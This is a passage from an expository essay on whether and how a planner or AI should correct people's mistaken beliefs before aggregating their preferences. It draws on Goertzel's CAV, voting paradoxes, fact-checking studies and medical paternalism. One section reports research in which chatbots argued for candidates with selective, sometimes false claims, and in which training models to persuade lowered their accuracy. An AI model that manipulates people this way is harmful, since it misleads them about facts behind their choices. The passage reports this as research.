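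The no-betting condition doesn't catch the mistake either, since both people would gain if the juice were safe. Those who proposed the condition don't require the shared belief to lie within the range of people's actual beliefs, because everyone may be wrong together. An earlier criterion by Markus Brunnermeier and colleagues does require this, so a planner who uses it can't correct people's error when the truth lies outside that range. *Robust Social Planning* (2025), which studies a planner who worries that people's beliefs are distorted, credits Brunnermeier and colleagues with starting research on the problem.

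People's reported beliefs can also be unanimous and reasonable but still mislead a planner who takes them at face value. Mongin shows this with an urn of black and white balls, most of them black. Suppose one in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. The planner asks each how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls in total, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10 per cent, because the other ball would have to be white too. Someone who drew a black one will answer 90 per cent. If both answer 10 per cent, the average is also 10 per cent. But both must have drawn white balls, so the true probability is 100 per cent.

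*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar objection to the restricted Pareto condition of 2004, which can require the group to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled what they knew. The paper adds that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition already knows enough to pool their information. In *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, Schoenebeck and Tao describe the same problem in elections. Even when every voter's preference depends on the facts, people who vote on their own private information may fail to elect the option they would all prefer.

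A planner who knows the truth can solve both problems by replacing everyone's beliefs with his own. The *ex post* school of welfare economics, which includes Peter Hammond, supports a version of this. Its members apply the Pareto principle to outcomes instead of uncertain options, and the planner then combines people's values for the outcomes with his own probabilities. Mongin complains that the school gives only vague advice about where those probabilities should come from. The urn example also shows that the planner should study people's beliefs before replacing them, because they may contain information he lacks.

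The philosopher John Broome and others have objected that no outcome is final. The first duellist's +10, like Victor's aversion to doctors, may rest on further false beliefs, such as that he won't hang for murder. A planner who corrects only his estimate of his chance of winning leaves those beliefs in place.

People may also disagree about which preferences need correcting. Segal and Zhou (2026), in *Aggregating Wrong Preferences*, consider a society whose members each have their own view of how to correct everyone's preferences. They count a preference as wrong not only when it harms the person who has it, but also when it harms others, wastes resources or is immoral. They compare two methods:

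- Each member combines everyone's preferences as that member would correct them, and society then combines the members' overall views.
- Society first combines all the views about one person's preferences into a single corrected version, does the same for each other person, and then combines the results.

The two methods can give different results. Suppose Clara scores a plan at 1 for herself and 4 for David, while David scores it at 3 for Clara and 2 for himself. If society adds up all the scores, both methods give 10. But suppose it averages different members' views and multiplies the scores of different people. The first method multiplies each member's scores to get 4 and 6, then averages those to get 5. The second averages the scores for each person to get 2 for Clara and 3 for David, then multiplies those to get 6. Segal and Zhou prove that if both methods produce the same ranking, society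 must be adding up functions of the corrected values. This limits how a planner can combine corrected preferences, but the members still have to decide how much each other's corrections should count.

### Voting on the facts or on the conclusion

A group that doesn't trust anyone to correct its beliefs could vote on the facts and act on the result. Suppose three villagers agree to close their well if the water contains arsenic and their filter can't remove it, and to keep it open otherwise.

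| Voter | Is there arsenic in the water? | Does the filter fail to remove it? | Close the well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Carmen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on whether to close the well, it stays open by two votes to one. If they vote on each fact, a majority says that there is arsenic and a majority says that the filter fails, so they have to close the well. *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* describes a similar case with three judges and cites a 2002 impossibility proof by Christian List and Philip Pettit. A voting scheme that always gives consistent results has to give up some other attractive property, such as counting every voter alike or treating every question the same way.

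Neither voting on the facts nor voting on the conclusion is always better. If the water contains arsenic and the filter fails, Boris and Carmen are each wrong about one fact, but the vote on the facts still gives the right answer, which is to close the well. If there is arsenic but the filter works, Boris is right about both facts, and Carmen is wrong about both but still reaches the right conclusion. The vote on the conclusion then correctly keeps the well open, while the vote on the facts closes it unnecessarily.

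How often each vote goes wrong depends on how reliable the voters are. Suppose each has a 70 per cent chance of being right about each fact, independently of the others. If the water contains arsenic and the filter fails, the vote on the facts correctly closes the well 61 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the vote on the conclusion. If only one of these is true, the vote on the facts correctly keeps the well open 83 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the vote on the conclusion. A village that fears poisoning more than losing its well should therefore vote on the facts.

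If a planner replaces the villagers' false beliefs with the truth, the conflict disappears, because all three agree on what to do once they know the facts. If they had different values, for example because Carmen wanted to keep the well even if it was mildly poisonous, correcting their beliefs would not be enough to decide what to do.

### Goertzel's compromise

Under Goertzel's CAV, an AI would look for a single set of goals and beliefs to represent the whole population. *Coherent Aggregated Volition* gives four criteria for choosing it:

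- *Consistency*: the goals and beliefs should not contradict each other.
- *Compactness*: they should have a short description.
- *Similarity*: they should be close, on average, to the goals and beliefs that people actually have.
- *Evidence*: the beliefs should have evidence behind them.

Consistency counts against combining both duellists' confidence in one set, since they can't each have an 85 per cent chance of winning. Consistency doesn't help with the poisoned juice, because nothing contradicts the belief that the juice is safe until someone looks at the evidence. Similarity even counts in favour of this false belief, because both people hold it.

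Goertzel explicitly leaves open how to measure compactness and evidence, which system of logic to use for consistency, how to average similarity, how to trade the criteria off against each other, and which algorithm should search for the best set. The choice of average affects how far the result can neglect one person to suit the majority. Suppose one candidate matches nine people perfectly, with a similarity of 1, and a tenth hardly at all, with 0.1, while another matches all ten at 0.8. The ordinary average favours the first candidate, by 0.91 to 0.8. But the harmonic mean, one of the power averages Goertzel's proposal allows, gives the first candidate only 0.53, so the second wins.

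The weight on evidence matters most for false beliefs. Suppose two candidates are equally consistent and compact, and the AI scores them on the other two criteria:

score = (1 − w) × similarity + w × evidence

The weight on evidence is w. One candidate keeps a widely held false belief, and the other corrects it and changes the goals that depended on it.

| Candidate | Similarity | Evidence | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.4 |
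|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the error | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Corrects the error | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The AI keeps the error if w is below 0.3 and corrects it above 0.3. At w = 0 evidence doesn't count, and at w = 1 only evidence counts. Goertzel's "bias toward factual correctness" must lie in between, and these invented scores show that a small change in w can reverse the outcome. He suggests the AI might instead look for a Pareto optimum, meaning a candidate that no other candidate beats on one criterion without losing on another. But both candidates here are Pareto optimal, so someone would still have to choose between them.

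Goertzel expects CAV's users to argue about its parameters, and he considers this flexibility an advantage. He suspects that CEV would also have such parameters if anyone specified it as precisely, and that one of them might determine whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie. Unless the people who build or control the AI let the public choose the weight on evidence, they therefore decide how much other people's mistaken beliefs count. They would also have to decide whether to use one weight for every subject, since people may want a high weight for poisons and a low one for religion.

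A public vote on how much weight to give evidence would not avoid the problem. People who hold a false belief usually think the evidence supports them, so they might vote for a high weight and then object to how the AI measures evidence. Goertzel suggests that this measure could come partly from an average of people's own standards. But if most of a community treats its founder's word as evidence, his prophecies would score well on evidence as well as on similarity, and raising the weight might only entrench them.

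## How people react to corrected facts, alone and among others

A planner who corrects beliefs only in a model has to guess how people would react to the truth. Goertzel expected such guesses to be unreliable, because people fit their goals to what they believe and because each person's reaction depends on the people around them. Social scientists have tested parts of this claim by giving true information to randomly chosen people and comparing them with the rest.

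A fact can fail to change a group's preferences in several ways. People may not believe it, may believe it but want the same things as before, or may follow their neighbours instead. Goertzel's claim could be right about some of these and wrong about others.

### Believing the correction

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that corrections sometimes strengthen the false beliefs they are meant to correct, which they called a *backfire effect*. They gave people mock news articles containing a misleading claim. In two of their five studies, readers whose politics favoured the claim were more likely to believe it if the article also corrected it. If this effect were common, showing Fred that the diamond is in box B might make him more determined to have box A.

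Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 issues and found no backfire on any of them, although on about 80 per cent the size of the response varied with people's ideology. The two pairs of researchers later worked together on *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, in which Nyhan, Porter and colleagues describe two experiments they ran during the 2016 American presidential campaign, when party loyalty should have made people especially resistant to correction.

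The first experiment had 1,203 participants from one survey company and 2,983 from Amazon's online labour market, Mechanical Turk. Some read an article about birdwatching. Others read about Donald Trump's convention speech, which described rising crime. Some versions of the speech article added FBI figures showing that crime had fallen for decades. In some of those, Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, disputed the figures, and in some he also said that nobody should trust the FBI.

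Everyone rated the change in crime on a five-point scale, where 5 meant the largest rise. In the survey company's sample, Trump supporters averaged 4.17 if they saw no correction and 3.31 if they saw the FBI figures. Those who were also given Manafort's objections averaged about 3.6, so the objections undid over a third of the correction's effect. This group was still closer to the truth than supporters who saw no figures.

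The second experiment took place on the night of the first presidential debate. Trump had said that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio, and half the participants read that unemployment in both states had fallen. Reading this moved Trump's supporters towards the truth by 0.54 points on a five-point scale and Hillary Clinton's supporters by 0.34. Later research has found that corrections very rarely backfire and usually move supporters of both parties in the same direction. The effects shrink over time but don't disappear at once.

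Many psychologists think people hold conspiracy theories to satisfy psychological needs, which would make these beliefs harder to correct. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections had been too weak and general. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, then argued against that specific evidence over three rounds, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

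The conversations cut belief by about 20 per cent of its starting level. Someone who began at 80 on the 100-point scale would typically finish at about 64, less sure but still leaning towards the theory. The effect lasted for at least two months and extended to conspiracy theories that participants hadn't discussed. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims true, 0.8 per cent misleading and none false.

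Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had applied the study's screening criteria inconsistently, which made some of their figures hard to reproduce. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 people, down from the 2,190 given in the original publicity, and the reduction is still about 20 per cent.

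Follow-up studies have extended the result. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, applies the method to beliefs rooted in centuries of prejudice. *Dialogues on Democracy*, by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, applies it to false claims about elections. The original team has also tried it on conspiracy theories about events so recent that little debunking material existed. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, 1,514 Americans with conspiratorial beliefs about the 2024 attempt to kill Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk talked to a chatbot, read a fact sheet or discussed whether cats or dogs make better companions. The chatbot could counter these theories too.

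The original team wanted to know what made the conversations work. One study in Rand, Pennycook and Costello's list *Human-AI dialogue research* found that the conversations reduce belief even when people think they are talking to a human. In another, *Just the facts*, the effect disappeared when the model had to argue without factual evidence. These beliefs therefore respond to evidence more than the theory of psychological needs suggests.

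### Wanting something different

The fact-checks that changed what Trump's supporters believed had no measurable effect on what they thought of him. In the crime experiment, their rating of him fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale in one sample and 0.21 in the other, both within the margin of error. Five days after the debate, supporters who had read the correction were less likely than other supporters to say he had won, but about as likely to plan to vote for him.

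The samples were too small to rule out a modest loss of support. More importantly, a voter who backs a candidate for many reasons has little reason to abandon him over one wrong claim about crime, so few people's support for Trump can have depended on whether that claim was true. The experiments are therefore a weak test of whether people's preferences change when their beliefs do.

Immigration looks like a better test, because people who overestimate the number of immigrants tend to be more hostile to immigration. John Sides, in an article for Good Authority, a political science website, describes a study in which Americans put the foreign-born share of the population at 28 per cent when it was 12 per cent. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, gave people the true figure in seven survey experiments over 11 years. In one experiment,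 estimates fell by 6 points among people who saw the figure and by 11 among those who guessed before seeing it. Their attitudes to immigration did not consistently change.

The 2016 draft of Hopkins, Sides and Citrin's paper gives results for four of the surveys. The results below compare people who saw the true figure with people who only guessed. Scores are on a five-point scale, where higher scores mean more support for cutting immigration.

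| Survey | How people saw the figure | Change in support for cutting immigration |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | As a correction after guessing | +0.24 |
| 2008 | Without guessing first | −0.29 |
| 2010, Knowledge Networks | Without guessing first | +0.23 |
| 2010, YouGov | Without guessing first | +0.04 |

The apparent backfire disappeared as the researchers kept repeating the experiment. Two of the first three results look like backfire, and any of the three could have supported a paper by itself. When the researchers combined the two surveys from 2010, the change was 0.10, within the margin of error. A planner who relied on a single survey could have predicted a reaction that was mostly noise.

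Economists have found the same gap between beliefs and policy preferences. Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans online and showed half of them information about inequality. That half could enter their income to see where it placed them in the income distribution, and what they would have earned if growth since 1980 had benefited everyone equally. They also saw that the economy had grown faster when top tax rates were high, and that only the largest 0.1 per cent of estates paid the federal estate tax.

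| Question | Answer without the information | Change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Is inequality a very serious problem? | 29 per cent say yes | +10 points |
| Has inequality increased? | 74 per cent say yes | +12 points |
| Should millionaires pay more income tax? | 74 per cent say yes | +5 points |
| Should the minimum wage rise? | 69 per cent say yes | +3 points |
| What average tax rate should the richest 1 per cent pay? | 30 per cent | +0.9 points |
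| Should the estate tax rise? | 17 per cent say yes | +36 points |

Policy preferences could have changed this little even if people weren't stubborn, because an effect that passes through two steps is often small even when everyone responds sensibly at each. If the information made 10 more people in every 100 see inequality as very serious, and a third of those changed their minds about the minimum wage as a result, support would rise by about three points, as it did. The information may also have worked in other ways.

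The estate tax is the exception. Support for raising it roughly tripled, and the effect was almost the same a month later. The share of people who said they would petition a senator to raise it also rose, from 23 to about 30 per cent, although nobody checked whether they did. Kuziemko and colleagues found that people had greatly overestimated how many estates pay the tax. Someone who opposes the tax because she expects it to take part of her parents' house loses that reason when she learns it almost certainly won't.

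The effect also depended on how the information was presented. The original version, which also said that the tax helps people to rise from one generation to the next, more than doubled support, while a drier version raised it by half. Of the people assigned to see the original version, 20 per cent dropped out of the survey, against 9 per cent of the control group, although those who finished were similar in most respects. We can be confident that people wanted a higher estate tax once they knew who paid it, but less sure how many wanted it because of that fact alone.

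All these figures are averages, so they are of limited use to a planner predicting how any one person will react. If learning the truth leads 20 people in every 100 to support a policy and another 20 to oppose it, average support stays the same although 40 people have changed their minds. An experiment can't directly identify those people, because it can't observe the same person both with and without the information at the same time. Researchers can compare groups, such as liberals and conservatives, but Goertzel was asking how a particular person would react.

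### Why a preference can outlast its reason

Suppose Leo wants less immigration because, he says, Mexican immigrants claim too much welfare. He learns that they claim less than he thought, believes it, and still wants less immigration. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) gave Americans this kind of corrective information and found, like earlier researchers, that it had little effect on their attitudes.

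Welfare may never have been Leo's reason. Hopkins and colleagues similarly suggest that people may dislike immigration on other grounds and then guess a high number for the immigrant population because it fits their view. If overestimates caused the hostility, correcting them should have the largest effect on the people who overestimated most. In the two surveys from 2010, those people reacted no differently from anyone else, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference.

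Another possibility is that welfare was Leo's reason, but when he lost it he replaced it with a new one, such as crime. This would be an example of the motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts" that Rovelo and colleagues mention. Nyhan and colleagues looked for a related response, in which Trump supporters who accepted that crime had fallen would credit tougher policing and longer sentences, which would fit their politics. They found no evidence of this. But Trump's supporters rated the article as less fair when it contained the correction, and they trusted federal crime statistics less, even as they moved their own estimates towards them.

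Perhaps Leo's preference also started with the false belief but no longer depends on it. *Constructive Alignment* cites research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference beforehand. If Leo has spent ten years campaigning against immigration, he may now have friends in the movement and think of himself as someone who opposes immigration. Similarly, Elena's attachment to dentistry no longer depended on the mixed-up test result.

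Finally, correcting a fact may not increase support for a policy if another belief gets in the way. For example, people can want less inequality and still reject a policy because they doubt it will work. Kuziemko and colleagues found that their information about inequality reduced people's trust in government, which was already low, at 16 per cent in the control group. In a follow-up experiment, they reminded people of lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout. This lowered trust further and reduced support for every policy against poverty except the minimum wage, which doesn't require the government to hand out money. When they instead showed people what existing programmes provide to poor families, support for most of those programmes rose.

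These explanations lead to different informed preferences. If welfare was never Leo's reason, his informed preference is the same as his stated one. If his reason is now a false belief about crime instead of welfare, the planner has another error to correct, and perhaps more after that. If his preference no longer depends on the belief, correcting the belief won't change it. If Leo distrusts the government, the planner has to find out whether the distrust is mistaken.

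An experiment could separate some of these cases. Researchers would ask people like Leo to rate several possible reasons for their preference, correct one of them, and ask for the ratings again. If people were replacing their reasons, those who gave up welfare should give crime more weight than before. The researchers could also correct every false reason at once for a different group. If that changed the preference when correcting one reason did not, the false beliefs had been supporting it together. If the preference still didn't change, it probably rested on something else.

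Other facts about immigration do change preferences. In *Informing Voters About Immigration Policy Fosters Pro-immigration Views*, Kustov and Landgrave (2023) told Americans how hard it is to immigrate legally, and support for more open policies rose. Sides mentions another study in which a package of facts about immigrants, including how well they assimilate, increased support for immigration. Like the fact about the estate tax, these facts describe what a policy does or whom it affects. Someone who wants immigrants to "get in line" learns that many of them have no line to join. Knowing that immigrants make up 12 per cent of the population doesn't help her decide whether that is too many.

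### When the chatbot has a side

AI systems can also change political preferences, and by more than the campaign fact-checks did. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had people talk to a chatbot that argued for a candidate. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. Opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by around 10 points. The chatbots relied mostly on facts and evidence, and were much less persuasive when the researchers prevented them from using any.

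The chatbots chose facts that favoured one side, and some of their claims were false, so this result doesn't establish that preferences follow the facts if someone presents enough of them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied the problem on a larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

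Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions up to 27 per cent. The most effective models filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. So if people's preferences change after an AI gives them a series of factual claims, the new preferences may not be informed. Somebody has to check whether the claims are true and whether the AI left out true ones that would have changed people's preferences in the other direction.

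In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers used the same kind of conversation to weaken a belief, and the fact-checker found almost no errors. Persuasion can therefore be accurate, at least when the persuader is arguing for something true. The risk of false claims is greater on policy questions, where both sides can cite true facts but training a model only to persuade does not reward accuracy.

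### Watching what others do

Most of these experiments study people one at a time, so they can't test the social half of Goertzel's claim. He does have a good case in theory. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that two nearly identical crowds can behave very differently. His example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to the town that marches every year in memory of a false miracle.

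Suppose 100 people march, and all of them learn that the miracle never happened. The first will now stay at home whatever the others do. The second will stay at home if at least one other person does, the third if at least two do, and so on up to the hundredth, who will stay at home only if the other 99 do. The first person stays at home, which leads the second to do the same, then the third, until nobody marches. But if the second person, like the third, needed at least two others to stay at home, only the first would stay at home and the other 99 would still march.

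A planner who knew the thresholds of 99 of these people exactly, but was slightly wrong about the other one, would mispredict what nearly the whole town would do. The result depends on the exact distribution of their thresholds, so knowing how likely each person is to copy the others is not enough. Real towns are rarely so finely balanced. If several people would stop whatever the others did, one person's threshold would matter much less.

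Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) looked for this sort of effect in two experiments with 4,581 people, reported in *Opinion Cascades and the Unpredictability of Partisan Polarization*. They divided Democrats and Republicans into separate groups, none of which could see the others, and asked them about new issues on which neither party had a settled position. In some groups people answered alone, while in others they could see how earlier members of each party had answered.

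Democrats and Republicans divided much more sharply when they could see earlier answers than when they answered alone. But which party supported a position could differ from group to group, because later members of each party followed the first few to answer. Someone who saw only one group could have mistakenly attributed the split to the parties' values.

A simplified version shows why an average across groups doesn't predict how the parties will divide in any one group. Suppose the first Democrat in each group tosses a coin to decide whether to support the proposal, and every later Democrat copies her. The Republicans do the same with a coin of their own. Over many groups, support in each party will average 50 per cent, just as it would if everyone had tossed a coin alone. But within any one group, each party's support is either 0 or 100 per cent, and in half the groups the parties are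 on opposite sides.

The experiments studied opinions on unfamiliar issues, not reactions to a correction. They matter to a planner because a correction can leave people in a similar position. If a whole community learns that its founder's prophecies were fake, its members suddenly face questions they have no settled view on, and they will probably look to each other for answers.

Copying others can also make a group more accurate. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, asked people numerical questions about politically charged facts. Participants saw estimates from others in their own party and could then revise their answers. Groups made up only of Democrats or only of Republicans became more accurate rather than reinforcing their errors, and the gap between the parties narrowed.

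A group can get closer to the truth without being told the answer if the people nearer the truth are surer of their answers and revise them less. Suppose three people estimate the foreign-born share of the population at 12, 28 and 40 per cent, when the truth is 12. Their average is about 27. If all three move halfway towards it, the average stays the same. But if the first keeps the same estimate and only the others move, the new estimates are 12, 27 and 33, and the average falls to 24.

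The process depends on some people knowing the answer better than others and being less willing to change their minds. On a new policy question, there may be no such people. Individuals also seem to respond to other people's opinions in fairly regular ways. Oktar, Lombrozo and Griffiths ran three experiments with 886 people on how they learn from a group's combined opinion. A model that uses Bayes' rule to combine the group's view with a person's prior beliefs best described most of them. So the unpredictability in Macy's groups need not come from erratic individuals, because people who all follow the same sensible rule can still reach different opinions if they start with different neighbours.

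### Mistakes about what other people think

Some false beliefs are about what one's neighbours think. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives took a job. In private, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Most underestimated how many of the others agreed.

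The researchers told a random half of the men the true level of support in their session. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Of the men who learned the true figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Three to five months later, about 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives. More of the informed men's wives had also had interviews, but the researchers found no clear increase in the number with jobs.

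This is hard to fit into the usual division between beliefs and desires. Most of the men already supported women's work, and the correction changed their estimate of how much their neighbours would disapprove. A planner who surveyed the men's private opinions would have reached a different conclusion about what they wanted than one who looked at their behaviour, which was based partly on a mistaken estimate.

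The men's choices did depend on what they believed about others' views, as Goertzel said, but here that made the result easier to predict. Most of them had erred in the same direction, so the correction pushed them the same way. If they had overestimated their neighbours' support, learning the truth would probably have discouraged them. Before correcting such beliefs, a planner therefore needs to know both what people privately think and what they believe others think.

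A correction can also go wrong because of its audience. In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) replied publicly and politely to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news, with a link to a fact-checking website. Over the next 24 hours, the material these users retweeted came from slightly less reliable sources and was more partisan and more hostile in tone.

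The effects were small. The quality of the sources that users retweeted fell by about 1 per cent, and hostile language in their retweets rose by about 3 per cent. What they wrote themselves didn't change. The study didn't measure whether they still believed the original story, so it isn't evidence of backfire in Nyhan and Reifler's sense. Some of them may have accepted the correction but resented the stranger who made it. People can admit a mistake in a private survey without losing face, but on Twitter their friends and opponents see them do it. A planner who tests a correction privately therefore can't assume it will work the same way in public.

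### Panels that meet and talk

In principle, a planner could avoid both the isolated survey and the online crowd by bringing people together under better conditions. Goertzel suggested changing CAV so that the AI counts only the goals and beliefs people show in a "reflective frame of mind", or so that someone teaches people to be more reflective before the AI combines their views. Deliberative polls are the closest thing to this that researchers have tried.

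The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling, the method used in the South Korean poll on nuclear reactors. Organizers choose a random sample of the public, provide balanced briefing material and experts from different sides, and put a moderator in each small group. Participants give their final answers in private and don't have to reach an agreement. In the best studies, a separate control group answers the same surveys before and after the discussions without taking part in them.

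*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a weekend in 2019 when more than 500 American voters discussed five national issues. Many of the most divisive opinions changed by far more than in any of the fact-checking experiments. For example, the share of Republican participants who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to come legally fell from 79 per cent before the event to 40 per cent afterwards.

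As in any deliberative poll, the discussion may have mattered as much as the facts. Deliberation also does not change everyone's mind, and opinion on the South Korean panel moved by only about two points. The organizers could reasonably have expected people to become better informed in both cases, but they could not have predicted from the method that opinion would shift dramatically in one and hardly at all in the other.

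If early chance decided these discussions, each small group should have settled on its own view, as the parties did in Macy's groups. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for signs of this in 21 deliberative polls by comparing opinions before and after discussion across 2,601 group-issue pairs. Members' views became only slightly more alike, and groups did not generally move towards the nearer extreme or towards the views of their more privileged members.

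The method may explain the difference. Every group in a deliberative poll reads the same material and hears the same experts, and nobody sees a running count of who supports what. Many participants also arrive with opinions they have held for years, while Macy chose issues on which people had few opinions. Organizers can therefore make it less likely that the first speaker decides the result. But this also removes some of the social influence a planner needs to account for when predicting how people would react in ordinary life, because participants go home to neighbours who never attended.

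### How much depends on chance

Goertzel's doubts about prediction are more justified for some reactions than for others. People usually move towards a correction, even an unwelcome one, so a planner can predict the direction of this change fairly well. The planner can also expect most political preferences to change little after a single correction, unless the fact is about what a policy does and people have been badly wrong about it. A group's reactions are predictable when people have the same mistaken idea of each other's views, or when some of them have good evidence and stick to it. They depend on chance events early on when the question is new, nobody has better evidence than anyone else, and people can see which way their own side is going.

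A planner can test whether people are deciding independently or influencing one another by giving the same correction to several separate groups and comparing the results. Suppose ten groups of 100 people learn a fact that, on average, leaves half of them in favour of a plan. If people decide independently, support should vary only because of chance differences in who is in each group, and roughly two-thirds of the groups should fall between about 45 and 55 per cent. If support is 85 per cent in some groups and 15 per cent in others, chance events early on probably decided the outcome, and the average of 50 per cent doesn't describe any of the groups.

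This gives a practical way to measure what Yudkowsky called spread. It also partly answers Goertzel, because a planner can discover that a reaction is unpredictable without being able to predict it. But it works only for corrections the planner can test on real people. A town has only one procession, and once its residents learn the truth about the miracle, nobody can rerun events to see what would have happened if someone else had stayed home first.

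## When correcting a fact may override a person's choice

A planner who knows how someone would react to the truth may still have no right to act on that knowledge while that person objects. In John Stuart Mill's classic discussion in *On Liberty* (1859), a man is about to cross a bridge that an officer knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought the officer could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

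Mill allowed the officer to stop the man only because the officer can't warn him. If there is time, a warning protects the man just as well and leaves the decision to him. Mill also required the danger to be certain. If the bridge might hold, the officer should normally warn the man and then let him cross, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill made exceptions for children and for people too delirious or agitated to think.

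Certainty matters because without it the officer has to know how much the man wants to cross. Suppose the man values reaching the other side at 1 and falling at −100. If the bridge is sure to collapse, he will never reach the other side, so the officer only has to know that he would rather not fall. If the chance of collapse is 2 per cent, crossing is worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−100) = −1.02, and he would turn back if he knew. But if he is hurrying to see his dying daughter and values reaching the other side at 10, crossing is worth 9.8 − 2 = 7.8, so he would keep going. The officer can't tell by looking at him how much he values crossing. The smaller the danger, the more the officer has to know about the man's desires before he can say what the man would do if informed.

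### The doctor who will not prescribe

The philosopher Joel Feinberg considered a harder case in his 1971 essay *Legal Paternalism*. (Paternalism means interfering with someone for her own good.) A doctor refuses to prescribe a drug because it would harm the patient, who could answer in three ways:

- He disputes the fact. He thinks the drug is harmless and the doctor is wrong.
- He accepts the harm. He agrees that the drug will damage him, and says that this is why he wants it.
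- He doesn't care. The drug will give him so much pleasure that he is willing to pay for it with his health.

Only the patient who disputes that the drug is harmful has a false belief to correct. He is asking for a harmless drug, so the doctor who refuses to give him this one is not going against what he wanted. She also knows more than he does about whether the drug is harmful, because that is a medical question.

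The patient who wants the harm already knows the facts, but Feinberg thought this wish so unusual that the state may delay him long enough to find out whether he is in his right mind. The patient who doesn't care about the harm makes no factual mistake either. The doctor may think he values pleasure too highly, but her training gives her no special knowledge of how much pleasure is worth. If she refuses him, she needs another reason, such as the risk that he will sell the pills.

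A patient may dispute a fact until he loses the argument, then say he never cared about it. The doctor can guard against this by asking beforehand whether he would still want the drug if she convinced him he was wrong. If he says no, he has told her his informed preference himself. If he says yes, they don't need to argue about the fact.

Feinberg's doctor only has to withhold a drug. Nora, however, refuses a safe treatment because she overestimates its danger, so a doctor who acted on her informed preference would have to treat her by force. Doctors generally let a competent adult refuse treatment, even for a bad reason. A patient's false belief can therefore justify withholding a drug without justifying forced treatment.

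### Refusing blood

The hardest medical cases involve beliefs like that of Ruth, who expects God to punish her for accepting treatment. Jehovah's Witnesses often refuse blood transfusions even when they need one to survive, and *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy* (Bock, 2012) cites an estimate that roughly a thousand die each year as a result. Witnesses believe that the Bible forbids consuming blood, that the ban covers transfusions, and that eternal life depends on obedience.

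Savulescu and Momeyer (1997), in *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?*, argue that patients need more than information to decide autonomously. Information helps them hold true beliefs, but they also have to think rationally to do so. Their choice need not be rational, but the beliefs behind it should be. Savulescu and Momeyer consider Jehovah's Witnesses' beliefs about blood irrational for two reasons. The Witnesses read the Bible too literally, ignoring its historical context and the contradictions between its books. They are also inconsistent, because followers of Jesus drink wine as his blood at communion and St Paul taught believers to live by faith, not as slaves to the law.

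Savulescu and Momeyer conclude that doctors should help such patients deliberate and not abandon them to irrationality. This duty to argue with the patient falls short of a right to give her blood against her will. But requiring consent to rest on rational beliefs raises the question of whether a refusal that doesn't rest on them counts, and this part of their proposal troubles Bock most.

Bock replies that the Witnesses are not inconsistent. They regard communion wine as only a symbol of blood, and Paul himself passed on the instruction to abstain from blood. Bock suggests that only evidence from the afterlife or from God could change a Witness's mind. He also points out that everyone relies on authorities for much of what they believe. If patients had to test their beliefs against rival views before a doctor respected their decisions, most people, religious or not, would fail.

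If nothing a doctor could show the patient would count against her belief, then it is doubtful that replacing the belief would correct it, just as it is in Ruth's case. This follows from his point about evidence, though he doesn't draw the conclusion.

Other beliefs that contribute to a refusal are easy to check. The Watch Tower Society, which leads the Witnesses, lets each member decide whether to accept some products made from blood, such as albumin. If a patient turns down albumin because she thinks her religion forbids it, a doctor can correct her mistake by showing her the Society's publications. She may also fear that her congregation will expel her for accepting a transfusion. That fear is accurate, because since 1961 the Society has expelled members who accept one and don't repent.

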